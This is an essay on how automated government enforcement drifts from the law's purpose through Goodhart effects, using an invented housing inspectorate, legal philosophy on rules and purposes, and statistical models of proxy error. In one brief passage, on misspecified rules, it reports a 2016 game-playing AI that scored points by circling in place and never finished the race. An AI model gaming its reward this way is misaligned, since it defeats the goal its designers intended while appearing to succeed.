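# When automated government enforcement serves its measures instead of the law's purpose

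## Purpose, rule, signal and measure: the parts of an enforcement system

In automated enforcement, government bodies use software to find breaches of the law and act on them. Tax authorities use it to choose whom to audit, welfare agencies to decide which benefits to stop, and environmental regulators to choose which sites to inspect. Some programs apply a short list of fixed conditions, and others use a statistical model of past cases. Ministers, auditors and managers tend to judge both kinds by a few figures, such as the hit rate (the share of flagged cases in which an official finds a breach), the error rate or the number of cases closed.

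The figures in an agency's annual report can improve while the law protects people no better than before, or worse. This can happen because an enforcement system has several parts between the harm the law exists to prevent and the reported figures, and most of these parts are stand-ins for something harder to observe.

### From legal purpose to performance measure

Imagine a city housing inspectorate responsible for 10,000 rented flats. The city passed its housing code to protect tenants from harm at home. The council judges the inspectorate by how many violations it closes each year, and a violation counts as closed once the landlord has sent proof of repair.

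| Part | What it is | In the housing inspectorate |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purpose | What a law exists to achieve or prevent, as its text, its history and the courts' reading of it show | Tenants do not come to harm |
| Rule | The written requirement through which the law pursues the purpose | Every flat must have a working smoke alarm and a boiler that an engineer has serviced within the year |
| Compliance signal | The observable fact that officials or software treat as evidence that someone kept or broke the rule | The landlord's photograph of the alarm, the boiler certificate, the inspector's checklist |
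| Selection or decision | The step at which software ranks or flags cases for attention (a selection algorithm) or decides them outright | Software ranks all 10,000 flats by the chance that a visit will turn up a violation, and inspectors work down the list |
| Sanction | What follows from a finding of breach | A repair notice, then a fine if the landlord does nothing for 30 days |
| Performance measure | The figure by which others judge the system or the agency | Violations closed, which the inspectorate reports to the council each year |

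A value of a performance measure becomes a target when someone gains by reaching it or loses by missing it. Suppose the council will cut the inspectorate's budget if inspectors close fewer than 3,000 violations. The chain that carries information from the flats up to the council now also carries pressure back down. Managers steer inspectors towards visits that produce closures. If the data staff also retrain the ranking software on past closures, flats that resemble those where violations were closed before will rise to the top of the list.

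### Where the chain can part

A rule may fit its purpose badly. Suppose most injured tenants in the city fell on unlit shared staircases, but the housing code covers only the inside of each flat. Landlords can then comply fully while tenants continue to be injured on the stairs. Lawyers call such a rule under-inclusive, because it leaves out conduct it would need to cover to serve its purpose. The code may also be over-inclusive, meaning that it covers conduct that doesn't matter to its purpose, for example by requiring repairs that protect nobody.

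Even when a rule is well drafted, the signal can fail to show whether it has been followed. The code requires a working alarm, but the photograph of an alarm on a ceiling looks the same whether or not there is a battery inside. An engineer can sign a boiler certificate without opening the boiler.

The next step is to summarise the signals in a figure. A count of closures gives a missing label on a fuse box the same weight as a boiler that leaks carbon monoxide. It includes a violation twice if an inspector closes, reopens and closes it again, and it omits flats that nobody visited. Checking one of these steps does little to reveal faults in the others. An audit of the photographs, for example, would find the dead batteries but miss the staircases.

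The number of closures can rise while inspectors deal with fewer serious hazards. Suppose the inspectorate has 10,000 hours of inspectors' time a year, and that a serious hazard takes ten hours to find, pursue and close, while a trivial defect takes two. In the first year, inspectors spend 8,000 hours on serious hazards and 2,000 on trivial defects, closing 800 hazards and 1,000 defects, or 1,800 cases in total. After the council sets its target of 3,000, they spend 4,000 hours on serious hazards and 6,000 on trivial defects, closing 400 hazards and 3,000 defects. The inspectorate has beaten its target with 3,400 genuine closures, but 400 serious hazards that it would once have dealt with remain in place.

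### Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern

The best-known statement about failures of this kind comes from monetary policy. Charles Goodhart joined the Bank of England in 1968, when economists disagreed over whether anyone could predict how much money people would want to hold. Goodhart (1997), in *Whither Now?*, recalls that the Bank asked him to estimate the relationship between money, incomes and interest rates in Britain. The results, published in 1970, suggested that it was fairly stable. The Bank concluded that if the relationship held, interest rates alone could control money growth, and the authorities could lift the direct controls on bank credit that they had kept more or less continuously since 1939. They lifted them in 1971. Within a couple of years, bank lending and broad money (a total that includes interest-bearing deposits) had grown far faster than incomes and interest rates could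 explain, and the estimated relationship no longer held.

Critics blamed lax monetary policy. Goodhart thinks much of the explanation lies in the reform itself, which freed banks to compete. They raised interest on large deposits so much that some borrowers could arguably profit by borrowing money and depositing it straight back.

A pattern across countries intrigued him. Equations of this sort performed poorly in most developed economies between 1972 and 1974, but the breakdown was almost always worst for the definition of money that the central bank had chosen as its preferred indicator. In Britain, the equations for the narrower definition continued to work well. *On Some Recent Developments in Monetary Economics*, a paper from the Reserve Bank of Australia, reports a similar result from work that Andersen published in 1985: in each country, the aggregate on which policy focused had a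 different relationship to the economy from the rest. The comparison matters because these were turbulent years, and turbulence alone doesn't obviously explain why the chosen indicator fared worst.

At a conference in Sydney in 1975, Goodhart turned the observation into what he calls a jocular footnote. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) gives the original wording, which says that a regularity observed in the statistics "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". By 1997 Goodhart was quoting himself without "tend to", so that the regularity "will collapse". The milder version suits the evidence better, since he was generalising from a few equations over a few years.

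Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who studied how to tell whether social programmes work, proposed a similar law. In *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change*, Campbell (1976) argued that the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, the more it will come under "corruption pressures" and the more likely it is "to distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". He adds to Goodhart's point by claiming that the work being measured gets worse, as well as the measure.

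Campbell gives the example of some American jurisdictions that judged their police departments by the clearance rate, the proportion of crimes solved. Drawing on work by Jerome Skolnick, he reports that officers could raise the rate by leaving complaints unrecorded, or by recording them only after solving them. They could also raise it through plea bargaining. A burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence the more unsolved burglaries he confessed to, and Skolnick believed that many of these confessions were false. A false confession raises the clearance rate and closes the case without catching the real burglar. Campbell also describes an employment office that rated its staff by the number of people they placed in work. The staff concentrated on the easiest cases and neglected those who most needed help, much as the invented inspectors moved from boilers to labels.

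Campbell called this evidence predominantly anecdotal and offered his law "at least for the U.S. scene". But one of his comparisons is useful in the same way as Goodhart's. In Chicago, elaborate precautions protected the vote count and few protected the census, yet people trusted the census more, and Campbell thought they were right. Jobs, money and power had always depended on the votes, while the census had played no part in political decisions until recently.

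The usual attribution leaves out the minor question of who came first. Manheim and Garrabrant say that Campbell arguably has precedence over Goodhart. Campbell had presented a version of his paper in Hungary in May 1974, a year before the Sydney conference. In *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (2020), Manheim treats the two men as having noticed the problem independently.

The sentence that people now most often quote as Goodhart's law comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". It appears in *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), her article about the audit of British universities, and FORRT's *Goodhart’s Law* traces it to a remark on examination performance. Strathern cites Hoskin, who put the law as "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure" in *The ‘awful idea of accountability’* (1996). Her version applies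 readily to an inspectorate, and it claims more than Goodhart did in 1975, when he wrote only of a tendency.

### Mistakes, corruption, drift and gaming

A Goodhart failure occurs when a signal or performance measure loses its link to the purpose because people or software are optimising it. Manheim and Garrabrant similarly define the effect as a collapse, caused by optimisation, in the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy, and they divide it into four mechanisms. This definition applies only if the link existed beforehand, as it did in Campbell's account of Soviet industry. Before planners set production goals, the total weight of a factory's output and the number of items it made were both useful summaries of its productivity. Once planners set goals, a nail factory would make its largest nails if the goal was weight and its smallest if the goal was the number of items.

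A plain mistake is a measure that never worked. If the council had judged its inspectorate by the number of letters it posted to landlords, the figure would have been useless from the first day, with or without a target. To tell a plain mistake from a Goodhart failure, an auditor needs figures from before anyone had a reason to care about the measure. Replacing a bad measure with a better one fixes a mistake, but it may only postpone a Goodhart failure because the pressure moves to the new measure. Manheim likewise treats choosing a metric closer to the true goal as a problem in its own right.

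Corruption in the ordinary sense is also distinct from a Goodhart failure, which needs no dishonest official. An inspector who takes money to ignore a broken boiler betrays his duty for private gain, and he could do so under an excellent measure or under none. The two overlap when staff falsify records to reach a target. Campbell uses "corruption" more broadly, for any distortion of an indicator or of the work it measures.

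Among the remaining failures, gaming differs from drift in being intentional. People game a signal or measure when they deliberately improve it without improving what it stands for. A landlord who photographs one new alarm on forty ceilings is gaming the signal, and a manager who splits each violation into three in order to close three is gaming the measure. According to ISRF's *Target Culture and How To Defeat It*, Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood found that English hospital trusts facing a four-hour limit in emergency departments drafted in extra staff while performance was being measured, kept patients in ambulance queues until managers were sure of seeing them in time, and put trolleys in hallways and called them beds. *Goodhart’s law* (2018), an unsigned online text that reads like an encyclopedia entry by Goodhart himself, says that authorities often want to show that their targets are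 met, and may hold back when they see someone manipulating the outcome.

Drift is a growing gap between measure and purpose, and it can happen without anyone intending it. Suppose tenants in the invented city start charging electric scooters in their hallways, and some of the batteries catch fire. The housing code has no rule on batteries, so the ranking software has no past violations to learn from, and the count of closures still looks good while more people suffer burns. Drift can also begin with what staff believe. Business of Government (2019) describes how employees whose managers track progress by customer surveys come to think that high scores are the strategy, and gives examples from government. Inspectors who have heard for five years that closures are what matters may sincerely believe that closing violations is the same as keeping tenants safe.

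Goodhart's original case looks more like drift than gaming, if his explanation is right, because the banks wanted deposits and didn't need to care how their actions affected the Bank of England's equation. Skolnick's police officers, by contrast, knew what they were doing to the clearance rate. Penalties and spot checks on records can deter people like those officers, but they do little against drift, because the records are accurate. Only a count of injured tenants would reveal the gap between the measure and the law's purpose.

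### What automation adds

All of this can happen without software, as it did when police officers produced false clearances and Soviet factories produced unwanted nails. The argument specific to automation is narrower and concerns discretion.

Suppose twenty inspectors used to decide for themselves where to go. Some tried to maximise closures. Others ignored the fuse-box labels, spent the afternoon on a boiler because there was a baby in the flat, and accepted a poor score for it. Their discretion partly made up for the mismatch between the count and the purpose. A selection algorithm replaces those twenty judgements with one choice of measure, applies it to all 10,000 flats in a single run, and can repeat the run every night. If the choice is poor, the error no longer varies between inspectors, so it no longer partly cancels out.

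Manheim and Garrabrant give a theoretical reason to expect trouble here. They argue that Goodhart effects matter more when more power goes into optimising the proxy, and that artificial intelligence adds to that power. Their paper classifies these effects using simple mathematical models but has no data on enforcement agencies.

Discretion lets officials use good sense, but it also lets them show favouritism and take bribes. Campbell observed that administrators like the freedom to make exceptions even to rules they designed, and he had a low opinion of how they used it. Writing about admission to social programmes, he called an administrator's own judgement "incompetent and partisan". With software, the choice of measure is at least in one place, where an auditor can examine it and the agency can correct it for every flat at once.

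The claim that automation makes Goodhart failures worse is therefore a testable hypothesis. If it is right, agencies that automate should see errors that appear quickly, run in the same direction across the whole caseload, and exceed those human caseworkers made under the same measure. If the caseworkers did as much damage, the problem is the measure rather than the automation.

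## Stating the purpose and testing the rule against it

A rule can stop serving its purpose long before an agency automates its enforcement. A program that then applies the rule without error will still produce bad results, so anyone who chooses or audits an automated system has to start by checking the rule against its purpose. Legal philosophers have debated how rules fit their purposes for decades, and much of that debate concerns a hypothetical rule banning vehicles from a park.

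### Vehicles in the park

In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, the Oxford legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart (1958) imagined a rule that forbids people to take a vehicle into a park. The rule plainly covers a car, but it is less clear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates, toy cars or aeroplanes. Hart concluded that the general words in a rule have a core of settled meaning surrounded by a "penumbra" of debatable cases. Logic alone cannot settle those cases, so someone has to take responsibility for deciding them, and Hart thought a sound decision would draw on some idea of what the law ought to be.

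The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller doubted that the ordinary meaning of a rule's words could settle even the core cases. In his reply to Hart, *Positivism and Fidelity to Law* (1958), he asked whether the rule against vehicles in the park would apply if a group of patriots wanted to mount a working military truck there on a pedestal as a war memorial. A truck is a vehicle in ordinary English, yet few people would think the rule was meant to exclude memorials. Fuller argued that nobody can tell whether a rule applies without knowing what it is for.

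Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, prefers another of Fuller's examples, because people can quibble over whether a truck on a pedestal is still a vehicle. A railway station forbids sleeping so that homeless people won't live there, and a tired passenger nods off while waiting for a late train. The passenger is clearly asleep, so an officer knows exactly what the rule requires, but the result is silly. Clear words are also the easiest to program, so an automated system is more likely to meet this problem than the park officer's uncertainty about what the rule requires.

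### Rules that catch too much and too little

In *Rules and the Rule of Law*, the American legal scholar Frederick Schauer (1991) treats every rule as a generalisation that will not fit some cases. For example, lawmakers who want responsible drivers set a minimum age of sixteen. The rule is over-inclusive because it bars some responsible fifteen-year-olds, and under-inclusive because it lets some reckless adults drive.

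His other example is a police officer who may ticket everyone driving faster than 55 miles per hour and nobody else. She decides only how fast a car was going, not what speed is unlawful or who deserves to be let off. Her rule covers a careful driver doing 60 on an empty, dry road but not a driver doing 50 in fog. If her instructions were to "ensure safe driving", she could deal sensibly with both, but drivers would have to guess what she thought was safe.

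A misfit of this kind doesn't prove that the rule has failed. Schauer's *Formalism* (1988) argues that a rule must be rigid to count as a rule. If officials set the rule aside whenever it produced a poor result, they would be applying its purpose directly, and the rule would be only a rule of thumb. An agency therefore needs to compare the rule's results across all its cases with those of whatever would replace it.

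### The price of precision

Lawmakers can avoid some misfits by enacting an open standard instead of a number. Montana once required drivers only to travel at a "reasonable and prudent" speed. Schauer lists this rule among laws so vague that they may have no clear cases, and Montana's highest court struck it down in 1998.

In *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules* (1983), Colin Diver wrote that drafters have to balance three qualities. A rule should be transparent (its words mean the same to every reader), accessible (people can apply it without much effort) and congruent (it produces the behaviour its makers want). A speed limit of 55 is transparent and accessible but not very congruent. A separate limit for every mix of weather, traffic and bend in the road would be more congruent, but no driver could remember them all.

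*Rules Versus Standards* (Louis Kaplow, 1992) compares laws by when their requirements are decided. Lawmakers decide most of what a rule requires in advance, while officials and courts decide what a standard requires case by case. Suppose a rule costs £1,000,000 to write and £50 to apply each time, while a standard costs £100,000 to write and £500 to apply. The rule saves £450 a case, so it recovers its extra £900,000 after 2,000 cases. Kaplow's argument implies that precise rules suit situations that arise often, which helps to explain their appeal in tax and welfare.

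Those invented figures leave out the harm done when the rule gives the wrong result. Suppose the rule produces one more wrong result per hundred cases than the standard would. If each wrong result does £10,000 of harm, the average cost is £100 a case, and the rule still pays for itself, but only after about 2,600 cases. If each does £50,000 of harm, the average cost is £500 a case, which is more than the rule saves, so the rule never pays for itself and a larger caseload increases the loss.

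### Reasons to keep a rule that misfits a case

Lawyers often defend a rule that fits its purpose poorly by saying that people can predict it and plan around it. Schauer accepts that this is sometimes a good reason but thinks it "often overstated". Another common defence is that the rule treats people equally. Two people who drive at 70 on the same road get the same fine, whatever the officer thinks of their cars or accents. This protects people where officials have favourites, but the rule does it by ignoring differences, some of which may matter to its purpose.

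Schauer puts more weight on officials' mistakes. An officer who may set a rule aside whenever it looks silly will sometimes be wrong about what is silly. Schauer imagines a police officer who needs a court order for electronic surveillance, except in a few kinds of emergency, but is sure that skipping the order would stop a dangerous criminal. The officer may be right, but lawmakers have to choose one procedure for every officer and every case. Schauer thinks they can reasonably prefer a procedure that produces six mistakes in a thousand to one that produces ten. He adds that they should also weigh how much harm each mistake does.

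His remaining reason is that even if Congress could improve the US Constitution by rewriting it, it shouldn't necessarily have the power to do so. Similarly, a caseworker who revises a benefit rule takes over a decision that belongs to the legislature, even if her version is better.

Schauer describes American law as giving rules presumptive force. An official applies the rule unless she notices a very strong reason not to, and she takes only a quick look for such reasons. He doesn't claim that officials should always follow rules.

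These arguments also show when a rule is no longer worth keeping. The rule's six mistakes in a thousand cases were acceptable only because officials using their own judgement would make ten. If circumstances change, the same rule, followed and applied exactly as before, may get thirty cases in a thousand wrong. If officials would still get only ten wrong, the argument from error becomes a reason to prefer their judgement.

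### Creative compliance

The number of misfits can also grow because people create them deliberately. In *The Elusive Spirit of the Law* (1991), Doreen McBarnet and Christopher Whelan described how people use the letter of the law to escape its purpose without breaking the law, which they called creative compliance.

An invented accounting rule requires a group's accounts to include every company in which the group holds more than half the shares, so that investors can see how much the group owes. A manufacturer has assets of £500 million and debts of £300 million, so its shareholders' stake is £200 million. It wants to borrow another £200 million for a factory. If it borrows directly, its accounts will show debts of £500 million, or £2.50 for every £1 of the shareholders' stake.

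The manufacturer's lawyers set up a separate company to borrow the money and own the factory. The manufacturer holds exactly half the shares and a friendly bank holds the rest. By contract, the bank receives a fixed fee and the manufacturer takes all the remaining profit. The manufacturer also guarantees the loan, so it will owe the full £500 million if the factory fails. Because the manufacturer doesn't own more than half of the new company, the company stays out of its accounts, which continue to show £1.50 of debt for every £1.

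A person or a program that checks the shareholdings against the register will find every entry correct. The carmakers who cheated on emissions tests were hiding a breach that better detection could expose, but here there is no breach. If the legislature lowered the threshold to 40 per cent, lawyers would start to design companies with a holding of 39 per cent. It could instead require groups to include any company they control in substance, but then somebody would have to judge each arrangement on its facts.

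### Misspecified rules

*The governance misspecification problem*, an article from the Institute for Law and AI, gives a general account of rules that fail in this way. Its main idea comes from AI safety research, which distinguishes what designers want from what they specify. In 2016, researchers at OpenAI wanted a program to win a boat race in a video game, but they rewarded it for scoring points. It scored by going round in tight circles and never finished the course. Governance misspecification, as the article defines it, occurs when a legal rule relies unsuccessfully on proxy terms or metrics. A proxy term is a word, such as "vehicle", that stands in for what the lawmaker cares about.

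One of its examples is the US Audio Home Recording Act of 1992. Record companies and equipment makers had long disputed whether people could lawfully copy music at home. Congress allowed home copying but added a royalty to the price of digital recorders. It also wanted to stop people from making digital copies of digital copies. Congress expected digital audio tape to become a household standard, so it wrote a detailed scheme for "digital audio recording devices", which it defined by their ability to copy a "digital musical recording". The definition of that term excluded anything stored on an object that also holds computer programs, such as a computer hard drive.

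Digital tape never caught on with the public. The Rio, an early MP3 player, took its music from a computer. When the record industry sued the manufacturer, a federal appeals court held that the Act didn't apply. The judges followed the Act's wording even though they acknowledged that any recorder could now escape the Act if its users passed the music through a computer first, and that this would "effectively eviscerate the Act".

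The D.C. Circuit (2020), the federal appeals court in Washington, reached the same result under the same definition. It found that hard drives built into cars fell outside the Act because they did not contain "only sounds", and it refused to treat the part of the drive that held the music as a separate object. Authors Alliance's *I Made You a Mixtape (Secs. 1001–1010)* (2026) suggests that the Act may be the most "quaint" of the fifteen chapters in its title of the US Code. A program could have checked every MP3 player on sale against the definition without error and still collected almost no royalties.

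### Conditions under which rule and purpose diverge

Four conditions account for most of the failures described so far, and an auditor can check a rule for each of them before examining any software.

The simplest reason a rule stops serving its purpose is that circumstances have changed since it was written. In 1991 the United States restricted exports of computers capable of more than 195 million theoretical operations per second, because they might help other countries design missiles and nuclear weapons. Ordinary machines soon passed that speed. According to the Institute for Law and AI's article, the government raised the limit to 1,500 million in 1994, and after five further increases it stood at 85,000 million by the end of 2000. A new number can repair a rule as long as the thing it measures still tracks the danger, but by then buyers could link cheap computers into clusters that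 outperformed most supercomputers, so no limit on the speed of a single machine could work. The controls nevertheless stayed in force until 2006.

A rule may also test for something observable in place of a state of mind or a need, which no record shows directly. The station's ban on sleeping is aimed at people who intend to live there, but it misses any who are awake when the officer passes. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to obtain information from a computer without authorisation. Read literally, it covers people who share a password with a partner or look at social media at work, though none of the law's drafters wanted to punish them. Courts eventually read its terms more narrowly, but only after prosecutors had brought cases based on the broad reading.

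Need raises the same difficulty in welfare. Suppose a heating grant goes to households with incomes below £15,000. A healthy man in a well-insulated flat qualifies on £14,900, while a woman with lung disease in a draughty house gets nothing on £15,200. An auditor can check for this problem by asking whether two people with identical records could differ in a way relevant to the law's purpose. If they could, the rule fitted some people badly from the start.

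The next condition is that people can redesign their conduct around a threshold, as the manufacturer did with its half-share. States do this too. In 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to place nuclear weapons in orbit. An object is not in orbit until it has circled the earth once, and the Soviet Union developed missiles that would come down before completing a circuit. The two countries closed the gap in 1979. When the US Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, Nvidia modified two of its chips to fall within the limits and sold them there until the department extended the restrictions a year later. It is useful to ask how difficult it is to move from just above a line to just below it, and whether doing so also reduces the harm. A driver who slows from 60 to 54 has probably made the road safer, whereas the manufacturer has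 paid some legal fees and left its investors facing the same risk as before.

Finally, a rule may diverge from its purpose because nobody has discretion to depart from it. An American statute once required people to file certain documents "before December 31", an obvious drafting mistake. In *United States v. Locke* (1985), the Supreme Court held claimants who had filed on 31 December to the literal deadline. Officials with some discretion would often have excused such a filing. Schauer thinks an official usually asserts less authority by excusing someone whom a rule needlessly catches than by extending the rule to someone it misses. A restaurant with a "no dogs" sign can admit a guide dog more comfortably than it can use the sign to turn away a bear. If he is right, removing discretion is most likely to hurt people whom a sensible official would have excused.

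Lawmakers may have counted on lenient enforcement when they wrote a rule. Gilbert (2015) calls a rule insincere when it mandates behaviour that differs from what the rule-maker prefers, such as a speed limit of 45 when the rule-maker wants people to drive at 55. Suppose a council sets the limit at 45 because it expects people to drive at 55 and the police to ignore them. If cameras then fine everyone who reaches 46, traffic will slow to below the speed the council wanted. Programmers who code the limit cannot learn of the council's preference from the text of the law.

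In 1988 Schauer imagined a society with roving umpires who threw a flag at every breach of every rule. He offered it as a thought experiment because logistical problems made it impractical. Cameras and databases have removed some of those problems, at least for breaches that leave a record.

### When a law has several purposes, or none

An auditor can use these tests only if people can discover the law's purpose. Schauer cites several critics who regard purpose as indeterminate, including the American judges Frank Easterbrook and Richard Posner, and says such claims are often correct. Even the park rule might exist to protect pedestrians, clean air or quiet. If the only aim was to spare visitors diesel fumes, the rule is over-inclusive, because it keeps out vehicles that emit none. If the aim was to keep out loud music, it is under-inclusive, because people can carry speakers in by hand.

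A rule's purpose may itself serve a deeper purpose. Schauer supposes that the town banned vehicles from the park to preserve peace and quiet, which it wanted in order to please its residents. A local Olympic champion is coming home, accompanied by a popular President who cannot walk, and the park is the only suitable place for their motorcade. Keeping the motorcade out would preserve the quiet but disappoint the residents. If officials may set aside a rule to serve its purpose, then by the same logic they may set aside that purpose to serve a deeper one, and Schauer sees no natural place to stop.

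The Institute for Law and AI's article calls the Audio Home Recording Act's exclusion of hard drives bizarre, but Congress deliberately left personal computers out of the scheme. In *Everything You Want*, Bambauer (2024) uses the Act as an example of legislative capture, in which special interests obtain a law that suits them. On that view, the Act was a bargain between industries, and the computer exclusion may have been one of its terms. The court that ruled for the Rio may therefore have enforced that bargain, even though it turned out badly for the record companies.

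One reply, close to Fuller's, is that a law's purpose is what a reasonable reader can see the law as serving, so nobody has to reconstruct what each legislator had in mind. This helps with the station case, where hardly anyone would defend arresting the sleeping passenger, but it helps less with the 1992 Act, because reasonable readers disagree about its purpose.

A judge who sets aside a law's clear words to serve its purpose must be confident that she has identified the purpose correctly, and must have the authority to act on it. An agency that states a purpose to monitor a rule needs much less, because it will keep applying the rule and report any gap between the rule's results and the purpose to whoever can change the rule. If the law has two purposes, the agency can track both. For the 1992 Act, it could have recorded how much of people's music copying took place on devices covered by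 the royalty, and left Congress to decide whether a low figure meant the law had failed.

That reply doesn't remove the disagreement. A welfare law may be meant both to pay everyone in need and to limit public spending, and no measurement can determine how much of one to give up for the other. But a selection algorithm with a single score sets a trade-off between them, even if nobody chose it. Agencies that write down both aims at least show the people with authority over that trade-off that there is a choice to make.

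### Writing down a testable purpose

The Institute for Law and AI's article recommends that legislators put a statement of purpose in the text of a rule and require regular reviews. It concedes that there is little empirical evidence on whether such statements work, and that agencies often treat reviews as a formality. A statement such as "to promote safe housing" makes that easy, because no result could contradict it. The following steps, applied to the invented housing inspectorate, should produce a statement that can be tested against results.

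1. Write a sentence about what should happen to people, without using the rule's own terms. "Fewer tenants suffer injuries at home" will do. "More flats comply with the code" will not, because it would be true of a useless code.
2. Note where the purpose comes from: the statute's text, its history or a court's ruling. If the sources support two purposes, write down both.
3. Mark every word or number in the rule that stands in for something else. A working smoke alarm, for instance, stands in for enough warning to get out.
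4. Check the rule against the four conditions above. For each one that applies, describe a realistic case that the rule catches and should spare, or misses and should catch.
5. Estimate how common and how serious these cases are, and compare the total with what the best available alternative would produce. Every rule will look bad beside one that makes no mistakes.
6. Choose in advance a result that would count as failure, and take it from records that the inspectorate doesn't control. If hospitals now treat 200 tenants a year for injuries at home, the council might agree to reopen the code if the number is still above 180 in three years' time, even if 95 per cent of flats comply. The hospital records could then lead it to the unlit staircases.
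7. Name the official who may excuse a single case and the body that may change the rule, and send both of them the results.

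## Predicting how a measure will fail

Once an agency has written down a law's purpose, it can often predict how a proposed measure will fail. It can start with the four mechanisms Manheim and Garrabrant describe, because they call for different remedies. For example, cleaner data will reduce the random error in a risk score but won't stop a landlord who has worked out how to lower his score. Here, a proxy is any signal or performance measure that stands in for the law's purpose.

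### Four mechanisms

Suppose the invented housing inspectorate's software scores each flat by its tenants' complaints. A flat may score high because it is dangerous, because its tenants complain unusually often, or both. Inspectors who start with the highest scores will therefore find less harm than they would expect from the scores. This is regressional Goodhart, in which selecting for an imperfect proxy also selects for the error in it. Manheim and Garrabrant consider it unavoidable, since every inexact measure contains some error.

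Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection favours extreme values of the proxy, where its usual relationship with the goal no longer holds. Suppose inspectors have found serious hazards in 5 per cent of 20-year-old flats, 10 per cent of 40-year-old flats and 15 per cent of 60-year-old flats. Software that fits a straight line to these figures will predict hazards in 35 per cent of 140-year-old flats and send inspectors there first. But the city rewired its oldest houses a few years ago, and only 4 per cent of them are dangerous. No amount of data on newer flats would have revealed this. More data can help in other cases, where a single relationship holds throughout but the software has learned too simple a version of it, such as a straight line instead of a curve.

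In causal Goodhart, the regulator's own action weakens the relationship between the measure and the goal. Flats with a current boiler certificate have fewer poisonings, mostly because careful landlords both renew their certificates and look after their boilers. If the inspectorate starts to renew every certificate automatically, the share of flats with one may rise from 60 to 100 per cent without making anybody safer. This can happen even when the regulator fully understands the original relationship. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of someone who uses a good model of wind speeds to choose a site for windmills, then builds so many that they slow the wind.

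Adversarial Goodhart occurs when someone whose aims differ from the regulator's distorts the measure. A landlord who learns that the score depends on complaints might offer tenants £20 off the rent if they don't complain. Researchers in strategic classification study part of this problem, namely how people change their data once they know how a system will judge them. The regulator can also create the adversary by offering a reward. Manheim and Garrabrant call this a cobra effect. The name comes from colonial India, where the British supposedly paid a bounty for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect it. If the council paid tenants £50 for each hazard they reported, some might take the batteries out of their own smoke alarms.

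An online critique, *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, objects that "adversarial" is too broad to be a useful category and that the regressional kind doesn't seem to be what the original law was about. The second objection has some merit, because Goodhart's equation for broad money stopped working, whereas a score with ordinary random error may still work well, as the arithmetic below shows.

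### What random error costs

Let M = G + ξ be a flat's score, where G is the true harm in the flat and ξ is the error. Suppose that G and ξ are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. A flat with G = 0 is average, and one with G = 1 is one standard deviation worse. The inspectorate can visit 1,000 of its 10,000 flats, and it picks those with the highest scores.

1. Variances of independent quantities add up, so M has a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41.
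2. The top tenth of a normal distribution begins 1.28 standard deviations above the mean. Its average is the height of the standard normal curve at that point, 0.1755, divided by 0.1, which is about 1.75 standard deviations.
3. The 1,000 flats therefore have an average score of 1.75 × 1.41, or about 2.48.
4. Harm and error have equal variances, so on average each accounts for half of that score. The average harm is 1.24.

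The chosen flats' average harm would be 1.75 if the inspectorate could rank flats by harm itself, and 0 if it picked them at random. So the noisy score gives 71 per cent of the benefit of a perfect one, even though it makes the chosen flats look twice as bad as they are.

The 71 per cent is also the correlation between harm and score. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) gives the general formula, ρ = 1/√(1 + ε²), where ε² is the variance of the error divided by the variance of the harm. With normal distributions, the average harm in the top tenth is 1.75 times ρ. If the inspectorate halved the variance of the error, the correlation would rise to 0.82 and the average harm to 1.43. If the error had three times the variance of the harm, the correlation would be 0.5 and the average harm 0.88.

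Average harm keeps rising as the selection narrows, to 1.88 for the top hundred flats by score and about 2.38 for the top ten. But the score is a poorer guide to differences among the flats it selects. Its correlation with harm is 0.71 across all 10,000 flats, 0.38 within the top thousand and 0.30 within the top hundred. An auditor who examined only the flats that inspectors had visited might conclude that the score was nearly useless, although its main benefit had been to keep safe flats off the list.

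Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, call this pattern benign. As the threshold for selection rises, the correlation between score and harm among the selected cases falls towards zero, but the harm expected in those cases continues to rise. They prove that this holds for normal distributions even when error and harm are related, provided that harm varies more than the error does. The relationship affects how much of a very high score reflects harm. If harm has a variance of 2 and the error a variance of 1, the share is about two-thirds when the two are independent. It falls to about 63 per cent if their covariance is 0.5, meaning that the score tends to exaggerate the danger in dangerous flats, and rises to 75 per cent if the covariance is −0.5.

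### Errors with heavy tails

Some errors are much more extreme than a normal distribution would allow. A distribution is heavy-tailed when the chance of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential curve. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) notes that when two independent heavy-tailed quantities add up to a large total, the most likely reason is that one of them is enormous, rather than that both are fairly large.

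A simplified example shows the same effect. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 flats are dangerous, with a harm of 10 each, and the rest have a harm of 0. The score equals the harm, except that a data-entry fault adds 20 points to 20 flats at random. The correlation between score and harm is 0.74, slightly higher than in the normal case.

If the inspectorate visits the 120 highest-ranked flats, inspectors will find all 100 dangerous ones. If it has time for only 20 visits, they will go to the 20 flats with faulty records, which rank highest. On average only 0.2 of those flats will be dangerous, the same as if the inspectorate had chosen 20 flats at random. Being more selective therefore lowers the hit rate from 83 per cent to 1 per cent.

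Kwa and colleagues prove a general version of this for errors that are independent of the goal. If the error has a sufficiently heavier tail than the goal, raising the threshold far enough brings the expected value of the goal back to its ordinary average. If the error's tail is light enough and the goal has no upper limit, raising the threshold keeps improving the results.

Majka and El-Mhamdi sort the possible outcomes by the tails of the goal and the error. In terms of the inspectorate:

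| Tail of true harm | Tail of the error | What happens as the threshold rises |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy | Light, independent of harm | No Goodhart effect: the score stays informative and inspectors find ever greater harm |
| Light | Light | Benign: the score becomes less informative among the selected flats, but inspectors still find ever greater harm |
| Light | Heavy, independent of harm | Weak: the average harm that inspectors find stays below the maximum, however strict the threshold |
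| Heavy | Heavy, independent of harm | The outcome depends on which tail is heavier |
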